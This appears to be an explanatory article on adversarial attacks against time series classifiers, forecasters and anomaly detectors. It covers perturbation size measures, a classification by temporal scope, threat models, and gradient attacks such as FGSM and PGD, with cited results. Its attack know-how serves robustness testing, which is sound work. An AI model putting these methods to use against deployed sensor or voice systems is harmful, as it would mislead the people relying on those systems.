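# Adversarial perturbations of time series, classified by where and when they act

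## Time series models and the small changes that mislead them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the output wrong. Researchers first found such changes for photographs, where shifting the pixel values slightly in the right directions makes an image classifier return a wrong label, while a person still sees the same picture. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to time series. In one example, a neural network told Robusta coffee beans from the more expensive Arabica by their spectrographs (curves of measured light, which this field treats as time series). It labelled every test curve correctly before a simple attack and half of them correctly afterwards, which is no better than chance.

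### Series, models and windows

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, and each position in the list is a time step. A thermometer gives one number per step. A wristband that measures acceleration in three directions gives three numbers per step, and these parallel readings are called channels. A series is univariate if it has one channel and multivariate if it has several.

Three kinds of model come up repeatedly. A classifier reads a series and returns a label, such as "normal heartbeat", usually with a probability for each possible label. A forecaster reads recent history and predicts the values at the next steps. An anomaly detector scores how unusual the data look. One common design learns to compress and rebuild stretches of ordinary data, then gives a high score to any stretch it rebuilds badly.

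Forecasting models have changed the most. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), on attacks against energy forecasting, traces their development from statistical formulas such as ARIMA through neural networks to large pretrained models. One of these pretrained models, Google's TimesFM, was trained on billions of data points from many fields and can forecast a new series without further training. However, *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that it forecasts each channel separately and does not account for how the channels move together.

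A forecasting model processes a long record a fixed number of consecutive steps at a time. These steps form the input window, which then slides forward. Suppose the record is eight hourly temperatures: 12, 14, 13, 17, 16, 15, 18, 20. With a four-step window, a one-step forecast, and the window moving one step at a time, the record gives four inputs.

| Window | Input | Next value | Place of the 17 |
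|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 14, 13, **17** | 16 | fourth |
| 2 | 14, 13, **17**, 16 | 15 | third |
| 3 | 13, **17**, 16, 15 | 18 | second |
| 4 | **17**, 16, 15, 18 | 20 | first |

The thermometer recorded 17 once, but that reading appears in four of the forecaster's inputs, at a different position in each. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) gives the number of inputs as T − L − H + 1 for a series of T steps, where each input has L steps and the model predicts the next H. In the paper's experiments L is 96, so a value away from the ends of the record appears in 96 different inputs.

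How far the window moves each time determines whether successive windows overlap. Moving it four steps instead of one would cut the eight temperatures into two separate blocks, and no value would appear twice. Anomaly detectors often learn from overlapping windows, but according to *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), several recent benchmarks test them only on separate ones. The same study found that overlapping windows at test time improved detection by up to 28% on average. For classifiers, the choice rarely arises on benchmark data, where each recording is already a complete input with its own label, but it does arise when a classifier runs on a live stream.

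### How large a perturbation is

A perturbation is an array of the same shape as the input, with one number for each time step and channel. The attacker adds it entry by entry: x′ = x + δ, where x is the clean input and δ the perturbation. Take steps two to seven of the temperature record as a six-step window, and add a small δ:

x = (14, 13, 17, 16, 15, 18)

δ = (0, 0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.4, −0.2)

x′ = (14, 13.2, 16.9, 16, 15.4, 17.8)

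Researchers usually measure the size of δ with one of four norms, though the first is only loosely called a norm.

| Measure | Symbol | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed entries | ℓ0 | count the non-zero entries | 4 |
| Sum of absolute changes | ℓ1 | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Euclidean length | ℓ2 | √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04) | 0.5 |
| Largest change | ℓ∞ | biggest entry, ignoring sign | 0.4 |

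These measures can give very different results. A single spike of 0.5 at one step has the same Euclidean length as this δ. A shift of 0.2 at every one of the six steps has nearly the same length, 0.49, yet its largest change is less than half that of the spike. With several channels, the number of changes is also ambiguous. Changing all three channels of a wristband at one moment alters three entries but only one time step, and papers use both counts.

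An attacker's budget limits how much a series may be changed. It is usually a cap, written ε, on the change to any single point, so the total change allowed grows with the length of the series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for all 85 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection for classification. This permits a change with a Euclidean length of at most 0.49 on ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have 24 steps, and 2.24 on FordA, whose series have 500 measurements of engine noise. ItalyPowerDemand was the second hardest dataset to attack, which they also attribute to its short series giving the attacker fewer points to change.

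One cap may therefore not be enough. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limits both the share of time steps that may change and the size of the change at any step. If the rule allowed changes to at most half the steps, each no larger than 0.4, the δ above would break it by changing four of the six steps.

The same ε can mean different budgets in different papers. For Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, 0.1 is an absolute limit. For Su and colleagues, it is a tenth of the recorded value, so a reading of 20 may change by 2 and a reading of 0 may not change at all. Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input, which is slightly odd because variance has squared units. Taken literally, converting a series from metres to centimetres makes every value a hundred times larger and the permitted change ten thousand times larger. Comparing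 two robustness results therefore requires first checking how each paper defines ε.

### What the gradient tells an attacker

Size alone does not make a perturbation adversarial. Suppose a simple forecaster predicts the next temperature as 0.6 times the last value, plus 0.3 times the one before, plus 0.1 times the one before that. For the clean window it predicts 16.9, while the temperature later recorded was 20. Adding the δ above raises the fifth value by 0.4, which raises the forecast by 0.12, and lowers the sixth value by 0.2, which lowers the forecast by 0.12. The two effects cancel, so the forecast stays at 16.9 and the perturbation is not adversarial for this model.

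Flipping one sign, so that the fifth step falls by 0.4 instead of rising, lowers the forecast to 16.66 and moves it further from the true value. All four size measures stay the same.

An attacker uses the gradient to choose the sign of each change. A model's loss is a number that grows as its output gets worse, such as the squared difference between forecast and truth. The gradient of the loss lists, for each entry of the input, how fast the loss would rise if that entry went up a little. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the model's weights, whereas the attacker adjusts only the input. In the temperature example, the gradient is zero at the first three steps, which the forecaster ignores, and negative at the last three, most strongly at the last, so the attacker should lower the last three and leave the others unchanged. Real networks are more complex, and their gradient changes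 with the input, so stronger attacks recompute it many times. The formulas appear with the attacks that change every time step.

The loss in this forecasting example uses the 20 values that came later, which a tester with benchmark data has but a live attacker does not. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring error against the model's own forecast on the unperturbed input, so the attacker tries to move the prediction away from that forecast.

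### Access, aims and transfer

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. The taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It also includes a range of gray-box cases between the two, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. White-box attacks assume a great deal about what the attacker knows, but NIST studies them because they test a system against the worst case, and a test that omits them can easily overstate the model's robustness.

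An attacker with only black-box access can still estimate the model's gradient by raising each entry slightly in turn, querying the model again, and measuring how far the output moved. For a univariate window of 96 steps, each estimate takes 97 queries, including one for the starting point. Forecasters are convenient targets because their output is a number that changes with almost any small change to an input that matters, whereas the output of a classifier that returns only a label stays the same until the label flips.

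Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as Arabica. A forecaster has no labels, so an untargeted attack makes the forecast as bad as possible and a targeted attack steers it towards a chosen curve. Zhang and colleagues build that curve from the clean forecast by stretching it, flipping it, shifting selected steps or adding a steady drift. If the clean forecast is 16, 17, 18 and the drift is 0.5 per step, the target is 16.5, 18, 19.5, which looks plausible even though its error grows at each step. *INTARG* (2026) also notes attacks that aim at over- or underestimation. The natural aims against an anomaly detector are to lower the score during a real fault or to raise it when nothing is wrong. *ARTA* (2026), a training method meant to make detectors more robust, concentrates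 on short, localized changes, arguing that they shift the score disproportionately while standard training already copes with ordinary noise.

An attacker who can neither see the target model's gradients nor query it can still train a substitute model, compute the perturbation on that, and apply it to the target. If the perturbation also misleads the target, it is said to transfer. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues computed perturbations on one network, ResNet, and fed the altered series to another, FCN. Their single-step attack cut ResNet's accuracy by 43.2% on average and FCN's by 38.2%, and their iterative attack cut them by 56.9% and 42.8%. Most of the damage transferred, but both networks were trained on the same data, which a real attacker may not have.

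The newer results for forecasting are weaker. Su and colleagues attacked four recent forecasting models of different design, using each in turn as the substitute for the other three. On electricity consumption data, their strongest method raised the squared error by about 26% when it used the target's own gradients and by 8% when it used a substitute's. On road traffic data, the increases were 9.5% and 2.1%. Transfer sometimes failed outright. Perturbations computed on a model named FreTS and applied to one named SegRNN left SegRNN's traffic error at 0.693, against 0.694 with clean data, and a standard single-step attack made SegRNN slightly more accurate. A poor transfer result is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, because the substitute may have been the wrong one.

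### Why photographs are a poor guide

Nearly all of these methods came from image research, as did the habit of calling small perturbations invisible, which is usually fair for photographs. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) changes a single entry by 37.72% in a photograph and in an electrocardiogram. The altered pixel is hard to find, but the same change to the electrocardiogram makes an obvious spike. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares changing one point of a series to changing a whole line of pixels. A line plot shows each value as a height, so a reader following the line notices a spike like this one.

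Researchers agree less about which shapes stand out most. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, found that standard attacks leave spikes and a sawtooth, and they designed an attack that produces smoother changes. Gu and colleagues objected to the flat-topped level shifts left by a similar attack and removed the *slow* components, leaving a fast wiggle. These remedies are opposites, but the shapes they were meant to fix have much the same origin. The attacks push many entries to the limit, +ε or −ε, which gives a sawtooth where the sign keeps flipping and a plateau where it stays the same. Whether a wiggle or a plateau is easier to see probably depends on the clean series. A fast wiggle can be hard to see in a noisy engine recording but would be obvious on a smooth temperature curve.

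Time series also differ from images in the values they can take. A pixel has a fixed range, but series in general do not, so Pialla and colleagues had to drop that constraint when they adapted an image attack. Data from particular sensors does have limits. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues, 2026) lists those that a believable change must respect, including the instrument's range, the continuity of the signal and the way sensors on one body move together. A perturbation can be tiny by all four size measures and still make the data describe a physically impossible arm movement.

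The largest difference, however, comes from the sliding window. An attacker can alter two photographs independently, but two neighbouring windows share most of their data. An attack that treats every window as a fresh input might change the 17 in the temperature record to 17.4 in the first window and 16.6 in the second, even though both values are supposed to be the same thermometer reading. Su and colleagues state the rule that an attacker cannot change a value once it has entered the record. An attacker who sits between the database and the model could in principle rewrite each window, but would have to alter the same reading each time, and anyone who compared two successive windows would notice.

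*GENADA* (2026) lists the usual criteria for classifying attacks: the attacker's access, the size measure, and the method that produces the perturbation. None of these specifies which time steps a perturbation changes, how many inputs share it, or what data had arrived when the attacker chose it. Kurniawan and colleagues made temporal scope a separate dimension in their review of 127 papers.

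## Classifying a perturbation by where and when it acts

Kurniawan and colleagues divide temporal scope into five classes: point-wise, window-wise, sparse, global (universal), and causal or sequential. The other three dimensions of their survey are the kind of data attacked, the method that produces the perturbation, and the extent to which the attack has been shown to work on physical equipment. They describe each class of scope in one line, without a formula, which is enough to sort papers but not to build a test.

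### The five classes

The table expresses each description as a condition on the perturbation, where δₜ is the change at step t. The examples use the same six temperatures as before, x = (14, 13, 17, 16, 15, 18).

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Point-wise | each δₜ may take any value from −ε to ε, whatever happens at the other steps | (0.4, −0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4) |
| Window-wise | δₜ = 0 outside steps a to b; inside, the values follow one shape | (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0) |
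| Sparse | δₜ ≠ 0 at no more than k steps | (0, 0, −0.4, 0, 0, −0.4), with k = 2 |
| Global (universal) | the same δ for every input x | (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3) on every window |
| Causal or sequential | δ alters later predictions by way of earlier ones | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −0.4), which lowers the next three forecasts by 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27 |

Point-wise changes are strictly independent only if the budget caps each step separately. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, a large change at one step leaves less for the others. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) use such a budget for stock prices in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*. One of their settings allows a change of 1.6% to a single price, 0.51% to each of ten prices, or 0.16% to each of a hundred.

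In "window-wise", "window" means a stretch of steps inside the input window. In the example, this stretch covers steps two to four, and the changes follow the shape 1, 2, 1 multiplied by 0.2. An attacker with a fixed shape chooses only its position and height, while a point-wise attacker chooses six numbers.

The survey adds that attackers find the critical steps for sparse attacks through attention or gradient analysis, but there are other ways to find them. For instance, the attack in *Blackbox Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (2023) uses a tree search to find influential positions without access to the model's gradients. Defining sparse attacks by a limit on the number of changed steps covers all these methods.

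The alternating pattern in the table is a universal perturbation for the simple forecaster, which weights the last three temperatures by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, latest first. Because the forecaster is linear, the pattern lowers its forecast by 0.12 for any six temperatures. Neural networks are nonlinear, so one perturbation will work on some inputs and fail on others, and researchers report the share on which it works. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) reports shares above 83% against several audio classifiers.

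The causal example uses the same forecaster, but each forecast becomes an input for the next. Lowering the last temperature by 0.4 lowers the first forecast by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The second forecast falls by 0.264, of which 0.6 × 0.24 comes through the first forecast and 0.3 × 0.4 comes directly from the altered temperature. The third falls by 0.27, so the error from changing one value grows over all three forecasts.

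These classes overlap. Every example in the table changes each step by at most 0.4, so each is also a permitted point-wise perturbation at ε = 0.4. So if no point-wise perturbation within a given cap misleads a model, no sparse, window-wise or universal one within that cap will either. The converse does not hold, because a model may fail when all six steps change but not when only two do.

### Four questions behind the five labels

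The five classes that Kurniawan and colleagues list as alternatives overlap because their labels mix the answers to four separate questions: which time steps change, whether neighbouring changes depend on each other, whether the attacker reuses one perturbation on many inputs, and what the attacker knows when choosing each change. This breakdown is not in the survey.

A perturbation's location is the set of time steps it changes and, if the series has several channels, which channels it changes. Some attacks are easy to locate but hard to fit into the five classes. The survey describes an attack on a radar gesture-recognition system that altered only the padding, the filler values that bring short recordings up to a standard length, and left every frame of the gesture intact. *GhostPrefix* (2026), an attack on speech recognition, plays a short sound before the speech begins. This makes the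 altered input longer than the original, so the formula x + δ doesn't describe it.

Dependence between neighbours is harder to measure than it looks. The survey proposes a smoothness score, the average absolute difference between one change and the next:

(|δ₂ − δ₁| + |δ₃ − δ₂| + … + |δ_T − δ_{T−1}|) / (T − 1)

The score separates the point-wise example (0.48) from the window-wise bump (0.16), but it doesn't separate the bump from a lone spike, (0, 0, 0.4, 0, 0, 0). The spike also scores 0.16 because both rise by 0.4 and fall by 0.4. They differ in their largest change between consecutive values, which is 0.2 for the bump and 0.4 for the spike.

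The survey may also be unreliable on how particular attacks link neighbouring steps. It describes the smooth attack of Pialla and colleagues as using Gaussian process priors, statistical models in which nearby steps tend to have similar values, but Gu and colleagues describe the same attack as using a lasso-type penalty. Such a penalty on the differences between neighbours tends to produce flat stretches separated by jumps, whereas a Gaussian process usually produces curves, so anyone rebuilding the attack would need to check the original paper.

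Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each input, while a universal attack computes one for all inputs. The attack by Su and colleagues falls in between, because it changes a reading the same way in every window that contains it. Consecutive windows therefore share most of their changes, shifted by one position, but the changes are not reused on a different record.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from nothing about the input to more than the model receives. The attack by Su and colleagues is at the upper end. They choose the change at step t by adding up the gradients from every window that contains t. The last of these windows starts at t and runs for 96 steps, and its target is the following 96 values, so the change at t depends on data up to step t + 191, nearly eight days ahead if the readings are hourly. The perturbation is consistent across windows, but an attacker could not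 have computed it when the reading at t arrived.

Assumptions can also differ between experiments in the same paper. When Dang-Nhu and colleagues attack electricity forecasts, they set the target 50% above or below the model's clean forecast, so they need no future data. When they attack a trading strategy, they compute the target from the return the stock later earned.

The answers to the four questions combine freely. In *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) emit five 0.01-second bursts of noise to disturb a system that recognises one-second voice commands. The attack is sparse because, at 16,000 samples per second, the bursts cover 800 of 16,000 time steps, or 5%. It is window-wise because each burst is a contiguous stretch with fixed, identical values. It is also causal, in that the attacker times each burst using only the sound heard so far. The attack in *Exposing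 Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers* (2026) is also mixed, as it confines its changes to "sparse, connected segments".

### Two labels with two meanings

"Global" can describe how much of a sequence a perturbation covers or how many inputs it works on. The survey combines both meanings by defining a global perturbation as a single pattern "applied across entire sequences (universal attacks)". Elsewhere, it defines a universal attack as one pattern that works on multiple inputs, and lists it among the attacker's objectives. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "global" only for coverage, to describe any attack that changes every point in every window. This includes the standard single-step gradient attack, which computes a new perturbation each time and is point-wise in the survey's terms.

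How much of an input a perturbation covers is separate from whether it can be reused on other inputs. The single-step attack changes the whole input but is made for only that input, while the sound in *GhostPrefix* works on many inputs without overlapping any of the speech. Reusable perturbations are more clearly called "universal", and coverage is better given as a number of time steps.

"Causal" has a similar problem. The survey uses it to describe a model in which an early change affects later predictions because the model takes its own outputs as input or carries an internal state forward. The definition's source is Dang-Nhu and colleagues, whose attacker is not restricted in time and can read and change any of the 168 hourly values of electricity use before the model predicts the next 24.

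The other meaning concerns the attacker. Gong and colleagues require each change to depend only on data that has already arrived:

δₜ = g(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋d₋₁)

g is the attacker's rule, and d is the delay, in time steps, caused by computing and emitting the change. Until enough data has arrived, δₜ is zero. With no delay, a simple rule might add 0.4 to the next temperature if the latest recorded temperature was higher than the one before, and subtract 0.4 if it was lower. For the six temperatures, this gives δ = (0, 0, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4). The last temperature, 18, does not affect the perturbation.

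To check an attack that its designers describe as real-time, a tester can replace the data after some step, rerun the attack with the same random seed, and compare the two perturbations. If they differ at or before that step, the attack used data from later steps.

The two meanings of "causal" are independent. The voice-command system that Gong and colleagues attack returns a single label and has no forecasts to feed back, so their attack is causal only in the attacker's sense, while Dang-Nhu and colleagues' attack is causal only in the model's sense. "Causal" is the better term for the limit on the attacker's knowledge, and "autoregressive" already describes a forecaster that takes its own predictions as input.

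### Eight attacks by the four questions

According to Xiao and colleagues' account of earlier work, the nVITA attack specifies each altered value by its time step, its channel and the size of the change.

| Attack | Steps that change | Neighbouring changes | Reuse | Attacker's knowledge of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues | All | Separate | None | Whole input |
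| Su and colleagues | All | Separate | All windows containing the step | Whole record, including later values |
| nVITA, in Xiao and colleagues | n chosen values | Separate | None | Whole window |
| Gu and colleagues | Stretches that distinguish the classes | Linked by a frequency filter | None | Whole input |
| Abdoli and colleagues | All | Separate | All inputs | Nothing about the new input |
| Gong and colleagues | Five short bursts | Identical within a burst | Same bursts, new timing | Sound heard so far |
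| *INTARG* | Under 10% of time steps | Separate | None | Recent data up to the present |
| Dang-Nhu and colleagues | All | Separate, within a shared budget | None | Whole input; for trading, also later prices |

In five of the eight rows, the attacker can change all steps or choose which to change, and knows at least the whole input, so can compare every position before making any change. Abdoli and colleagues' perturbation also trivially satisfies the formula for a causal attack, because an attacker who fixes every change in advance needs no data from the new input. Gong and colleagues draw the same distinction when they contrast their method with universal perturbations, which attackers build offline and do not adjust to what they observe.

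The figures for *INTARG* and nVITA are not comparable as measures of sparsity. The 10% for *INTARG* refers to the moments at which the attack alters the model's input, whereas the n in nVITA is the number of altered values inside one window.

### From the attacker's access to the scopes worth testing

An evaluator should begin with what an attacker could change in the system, because that determines which scopes to test. Much published work starts from the attack method instead. Kurniawan and colleagues scored the papers in their review from 1 to 3 for how realistic the assumed attacker was, where 1 means unconstrained digital changes made directly to the model's input. The average was 1.7, and they consider this low realism the most serious quality problem in the literature.

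A point-wise attack with full knowledge is still a useful first test because it can make any change that a more restricted attack could make under the same cap. If a strong version fails, the model is probably safe from more restricted attackers with that cap, though the attack may have failed because it searched badly. If it succeeds, the evaluator has learned little about whether an attacker who can change only a few readings would also succeed.

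The first attacker to consider is someone who can edit a stored record, such as an insider with write access to a database. This attacker can see the whole input and change any past reading. *INTARG* objects that such data usually sits in secure systems with restricted access, so the evaluator should establish that the attacker is plausible. If so, the test should cover changes to all steps, to a few chosen steps and to contiguous stretches. A reading that appears in several overlapping windows should have the same altered value in each.

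An attacker with write access still cannot see future readings, so an attack on a forecaster in live use must not draw on readings that arrive after the forecast. This excludes Su and colleagues' method of computing the changes for the most recent readings, although their rule of one value per reading still applies.

An attacker on a live feed cannot change past values, so the test needs causal attacks. The evaluator must also decide whether the attacker can read a value before altering it. An attacker who controls a gateway between sensor and model can, and *INTARG* assumes this kind of access, since it examines the latest window, including the newest reading, before deciding whether to attack. An attacker who plays noise through a loudspeaker in a room cannot, because the noise mixes with speech the attacker has not yet heard. Gong and colleagues note that waiting gives the attacker more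 information but leaves fewer steps to change. If a gateway forwards readings once an hour, its attacker can study the whole hour's readings before altering any of them, so a test that forbids any look ahead would understate the threat.

If an attacker controls one sensor for a short time, the perturbation must be zero in every other channel and at all other times. The survey reports an experiment on wearable sensors in which attackers who controlled one of three devices succeeded in 50% to 100% of cases, depending on the actual activity and the one they wanted the model to predict. Access to only one device also limited what the attackers knew, because they had to estimate the other two devices' readings. These attacks were digital, and the survey found no peer-reviewed test of adversarial attacks on real hardware for wearable motion sensors.

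If an attacker can choose when to perturb a stretch of the series, the evaluation should search all possible positions of that stretch and report the worst result. If the opportunity comes at random, as with brief physical access to a device, the average over random positions is a fairer measure.

The remaining case is an attacker who replays a prepared signal without seeing the input. *AudioFool* (2023) argues that a perturbation of speech has to be universal in this case, because nobody can anticipate what the user will say. It must also work without being aligned to the speech, because a real attacker cannot make the two start at the same sample, as they usually do in simulations.

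When aligned as intended, the alternating pattern from the first table, (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3), lowers the simple forecaster's output by 0.12. If the repeating signal arrives one step late, every sign flips and the forecast rises by 0.12. *GhostPrefix* avoids this problem by placing its sound before the speech, and *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022) reports a universal perturbation that works regardless of when it starts. A test of this attacker should therefore shift the perturbation across the full range of starting points. It should also vary the strength because, as *AudioFool* notes, the attacker does not control how loud the signal is when it reaches the device.

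## Changing every time step

Robustness tests usually start with four point-wise attacks from image research: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative and momentum variants, and projected gradient descent. All four follow the sign of the gradient and change no value by more than ε. They differ in where they start, how often they recompute the gradient, and whether each step also uses earlier gradients.

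### One full-size step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy devised for images, computes the gradient once and moves every entry by the full limit:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here f is the model, y the correct output, L the loss and ∇ₓ L its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into 1, −1 or 0, so a time step changes by ε whether it affects the loss a lot or a little.

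Take a forecaster that multiplies its six latest readings, oldest first, by the weights (0.1, −0.2, 0.05, −0.3, 0.4, 0.6) and adds the results. To push the forecast up, the attacker raises each reading with a positive weight and lowers each reading with a negative one. With a limit of 0.1 per step, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the forecast rises by

0.1 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.165

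whatever the readings are. Flipping all six signs lowers it by the same amount. No other perturbation within the limit moves the forecast further, because each of the six terms is already as large as it can be. For a linear forecaster, FGSM is therefore the strongest possible attack.

Random changes shift the forecast less than the gradient attack does. If each reading independently moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the shift in the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.081, about half the shift from the gradient attack. The gap grows with the length of the window. With n weights of equal size, the FGSM shift is √n times the typical random shift, or nearly ten times for a window of 96 steps. A forecaster can therefore be robust to sensor noise and still fail against a gradient attack of the same amplitude.

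The attacker also has to know whether to raise or lower the forecast. For squared error, the gradient is 2(ŷ − y) times the weights, where ŷ is the forecast and y is the true value, so the sign of each component depends on whether the forecast is too high or too low. If the forecast is 0.5 too low, lowering it by another 0.165 raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.44. An attacker who guesses wrong and raises it by the same amount improves the forecast.

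The same arithmetic makes percentage increases misleading. The rise from 0.25 to 0.44 is 77%, but if the forecast had been 1.0 too low, the same shift would have raised the squared error by only 36%. A more accurate model can therefore look more fragile just because its initial error was smaller.

### Many smaller steps

In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, and a single large step can overshoot. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

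δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old δ, which starts at zero. The step size α is smaller than ε, and clip moves any entry that has passed the limit back to the limit.

Suppose a model multiplies two readings and an attacker wants the largest possible product. The readings are 0.4 and −0.2, so the product is −0.08, and each may change by up to 1. The gradient for each reading is the other reading. FGSM therefore lowers the first and raises the second, giving −0.6 and 0.8. Their product is −0.48, which is lower than without the attack. BIM with steps of 0.2 first moves the readings in the same direction, to 0.2 and 0. The first gradient is now zero and the second is still positive, so only the second reading rises in the next step. After that, both gradients are positive, and after eight steps in total the readings are 1.4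 and 0.8, with a product of 1.12.

That is the highest value within the limits, but the product has a second peak, 0.72, where both readings are negative. Projected gradient descent (PGD), from Madry and colleagues, uses the same update as BIM but starts from a random point within the limits. From a start at −0.3 and −0.6, PGD reaches the lower peak, so evaluators run it from several starting points and keep the most damaging result.

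Some tests require the random start. Zhang and colleagues measure damage as the squared error between the model's forecasts for the perturbed and clean inputs. Before any change, the two forecasts are identical, so the squared error and its gradient are both zero, and FGSM and BIM would return no perturbation. A random start moves the input away from this point of zero gradient.

However, PGD starts each entry at a random point between −ε and ε, so its steps must add up to at least 2ε before every entry can reach the far limit. Su and colleagues give their iterated attacks ten steps of ε/10, which lets each entry move by at most ε. An entry that starts at −0.6ε and should end at ε gets only as far as 0.4ε. Averaged over random starts, entries end at 0.75ε, which would cut the shift on the linear forecaster above from 0.165 to about 0.124. This probably explains why PGD did less damage than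 FGSM on all three of their datasets (4.6% against 6.1% on one of them), although PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack.

The fourth attack, MI-FGSM, comes from Dong and colleagues and adds momentum to BIM. With g for the current gradient and ‖g‖₁ for the sum of its absolute values, it makes two updates in each iteration:

m ← μ · m + g / ‖g‖₁

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(m), −ε, ε)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients the attack keeps. Suppose the scaled gradient at one time step alternates between 0.2 and −0.1. BIM moves that reading up and then back down, with no net change. With μ = 1, the momentum is the running sum 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, which stays positive, so the reading keeps rising. Dong and colleagues wanted a steadier direction mainly so that perturbations would transfer to other models. Su and colleagues' formula applies the momentum from before the current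 gradient is added. Since momentum starts at zero, a literal implementation would waste its first iteration.

### Results on classifiers

In 2019, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran the first broad test of these attacks on time series, which is now mainly of historical interest. They attacked ResNet with the single-step FGSM and the iterative BIM. On Ham, a set of food spectrographs, BIM cut accuracy from 80% to 21%. At least one attack reduced accuracy on every dataset except DiatomSizeReduction, where the network was right only 30% of the time before the attacks. Three artificially generated datasets were among the six hardest to attack. The researchers suggest that the classes in these datasets were designed to be easy to tell apart, so small changes could not turn one into another.

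*GENADA* repeats the comparison on newer networks, with limits of 0.3 to 0.4 and ten iterations. The table shows the share of predictions changed, first by the single-step attack and then by the iterated one. The LSTM is a recurrent network, PatchTST a transformer and ResCNN a convolutional network.

| Dataset | LSTM | PatchTST | ResCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons (electricity use) | 36.1%, 11.3% | 38.2%, 67.4% | 38.2%, 88.7% |
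| GunPoint (hand movements) | 53.3%, 82.0% | 87.6%, 96.9% | 6.4%, 98.9% |
| Strawberry (food spectrographs) | 82.4%, 87.3% | 62.9%, 89.3% | 22.7%, 96.9% |

A tester who ran only FGSM on the GunPoint ResCNN would have reported a robust model, and ten iterations fooled it almost every time.

In the first cell, by contrast, iterating made the attack weaker. This is not evidence of robustness either, because *GENADA*'s own method, which trains a second network to produce perturbations, changed 67.4% of the same LSTM's predictions when iterated. The gradient search missed most of these successful perturbations. When an iterated attack does worse than a single step, the tester should suspect a problem with the attack before concluding that the model is robust.

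### Results on pretrained forecasters

The gradient can mislead in the same way on large pretrained forecasters. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD for 300 iterations on four of them, using eight datasets and windows of 128 steps. They also ran SimBA, a black-box attack that tries one direction of change at a time and keeps it if the damage grows. The table shows the lowest and highest increase in error across the datasets, as a multiple of the clean error, so 1 means the error doubled.

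| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |

Under attack, TimesFM's errors rose to as much as about fifty times the clean level, but the attacks were allowed to make large changes. The figures average over caps of 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the input. For a series scaled to unit variance, the largest cap lets each reading move by one standard deviation. The figures also average over how much of the window the attack could change, from the latest quarter to all of it. Only a quarter of the settings changed every time step, so the figures don't isolate the effect of attacking every step.

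On all eight datasets, the black-box attack damaged TimeMoE more than PGD did, even though PGD had full access to the model. TimeMoE sends each input through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this switching disrupts the gradient. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert their inputs to discrete values, which also limits access to the gradient, and Zhang and colleagues report only black-box results for them in this comparison. Chronos's error rose by up to 1.11 times its clean level and TabPFN-TS's by up to 2.5 times. A gradient attack should therefore be paired with at least one gradient-free attack, because a tester may otherwise mistake a blocked gradient for a robust model. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a targeted attack that works without gradients, against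 forecasters built on large language models.

Researchers disagree about whether longer windows help the attacker. The linear example suggests that they do, and Zhang and colleagues found that going from 128 to 512 steps raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold when the attack could change half the steps. Su and colleagues found that the error under attack fell as windows grew from 48 to 120 steps, and they argue that the extra context makes forecasts more stable. However, they plot the total error after the attack, not the increase it caused. Longer windows often improve the clean forecast too, so part of the fall may not be due to robustness.

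### Optimising by frequency

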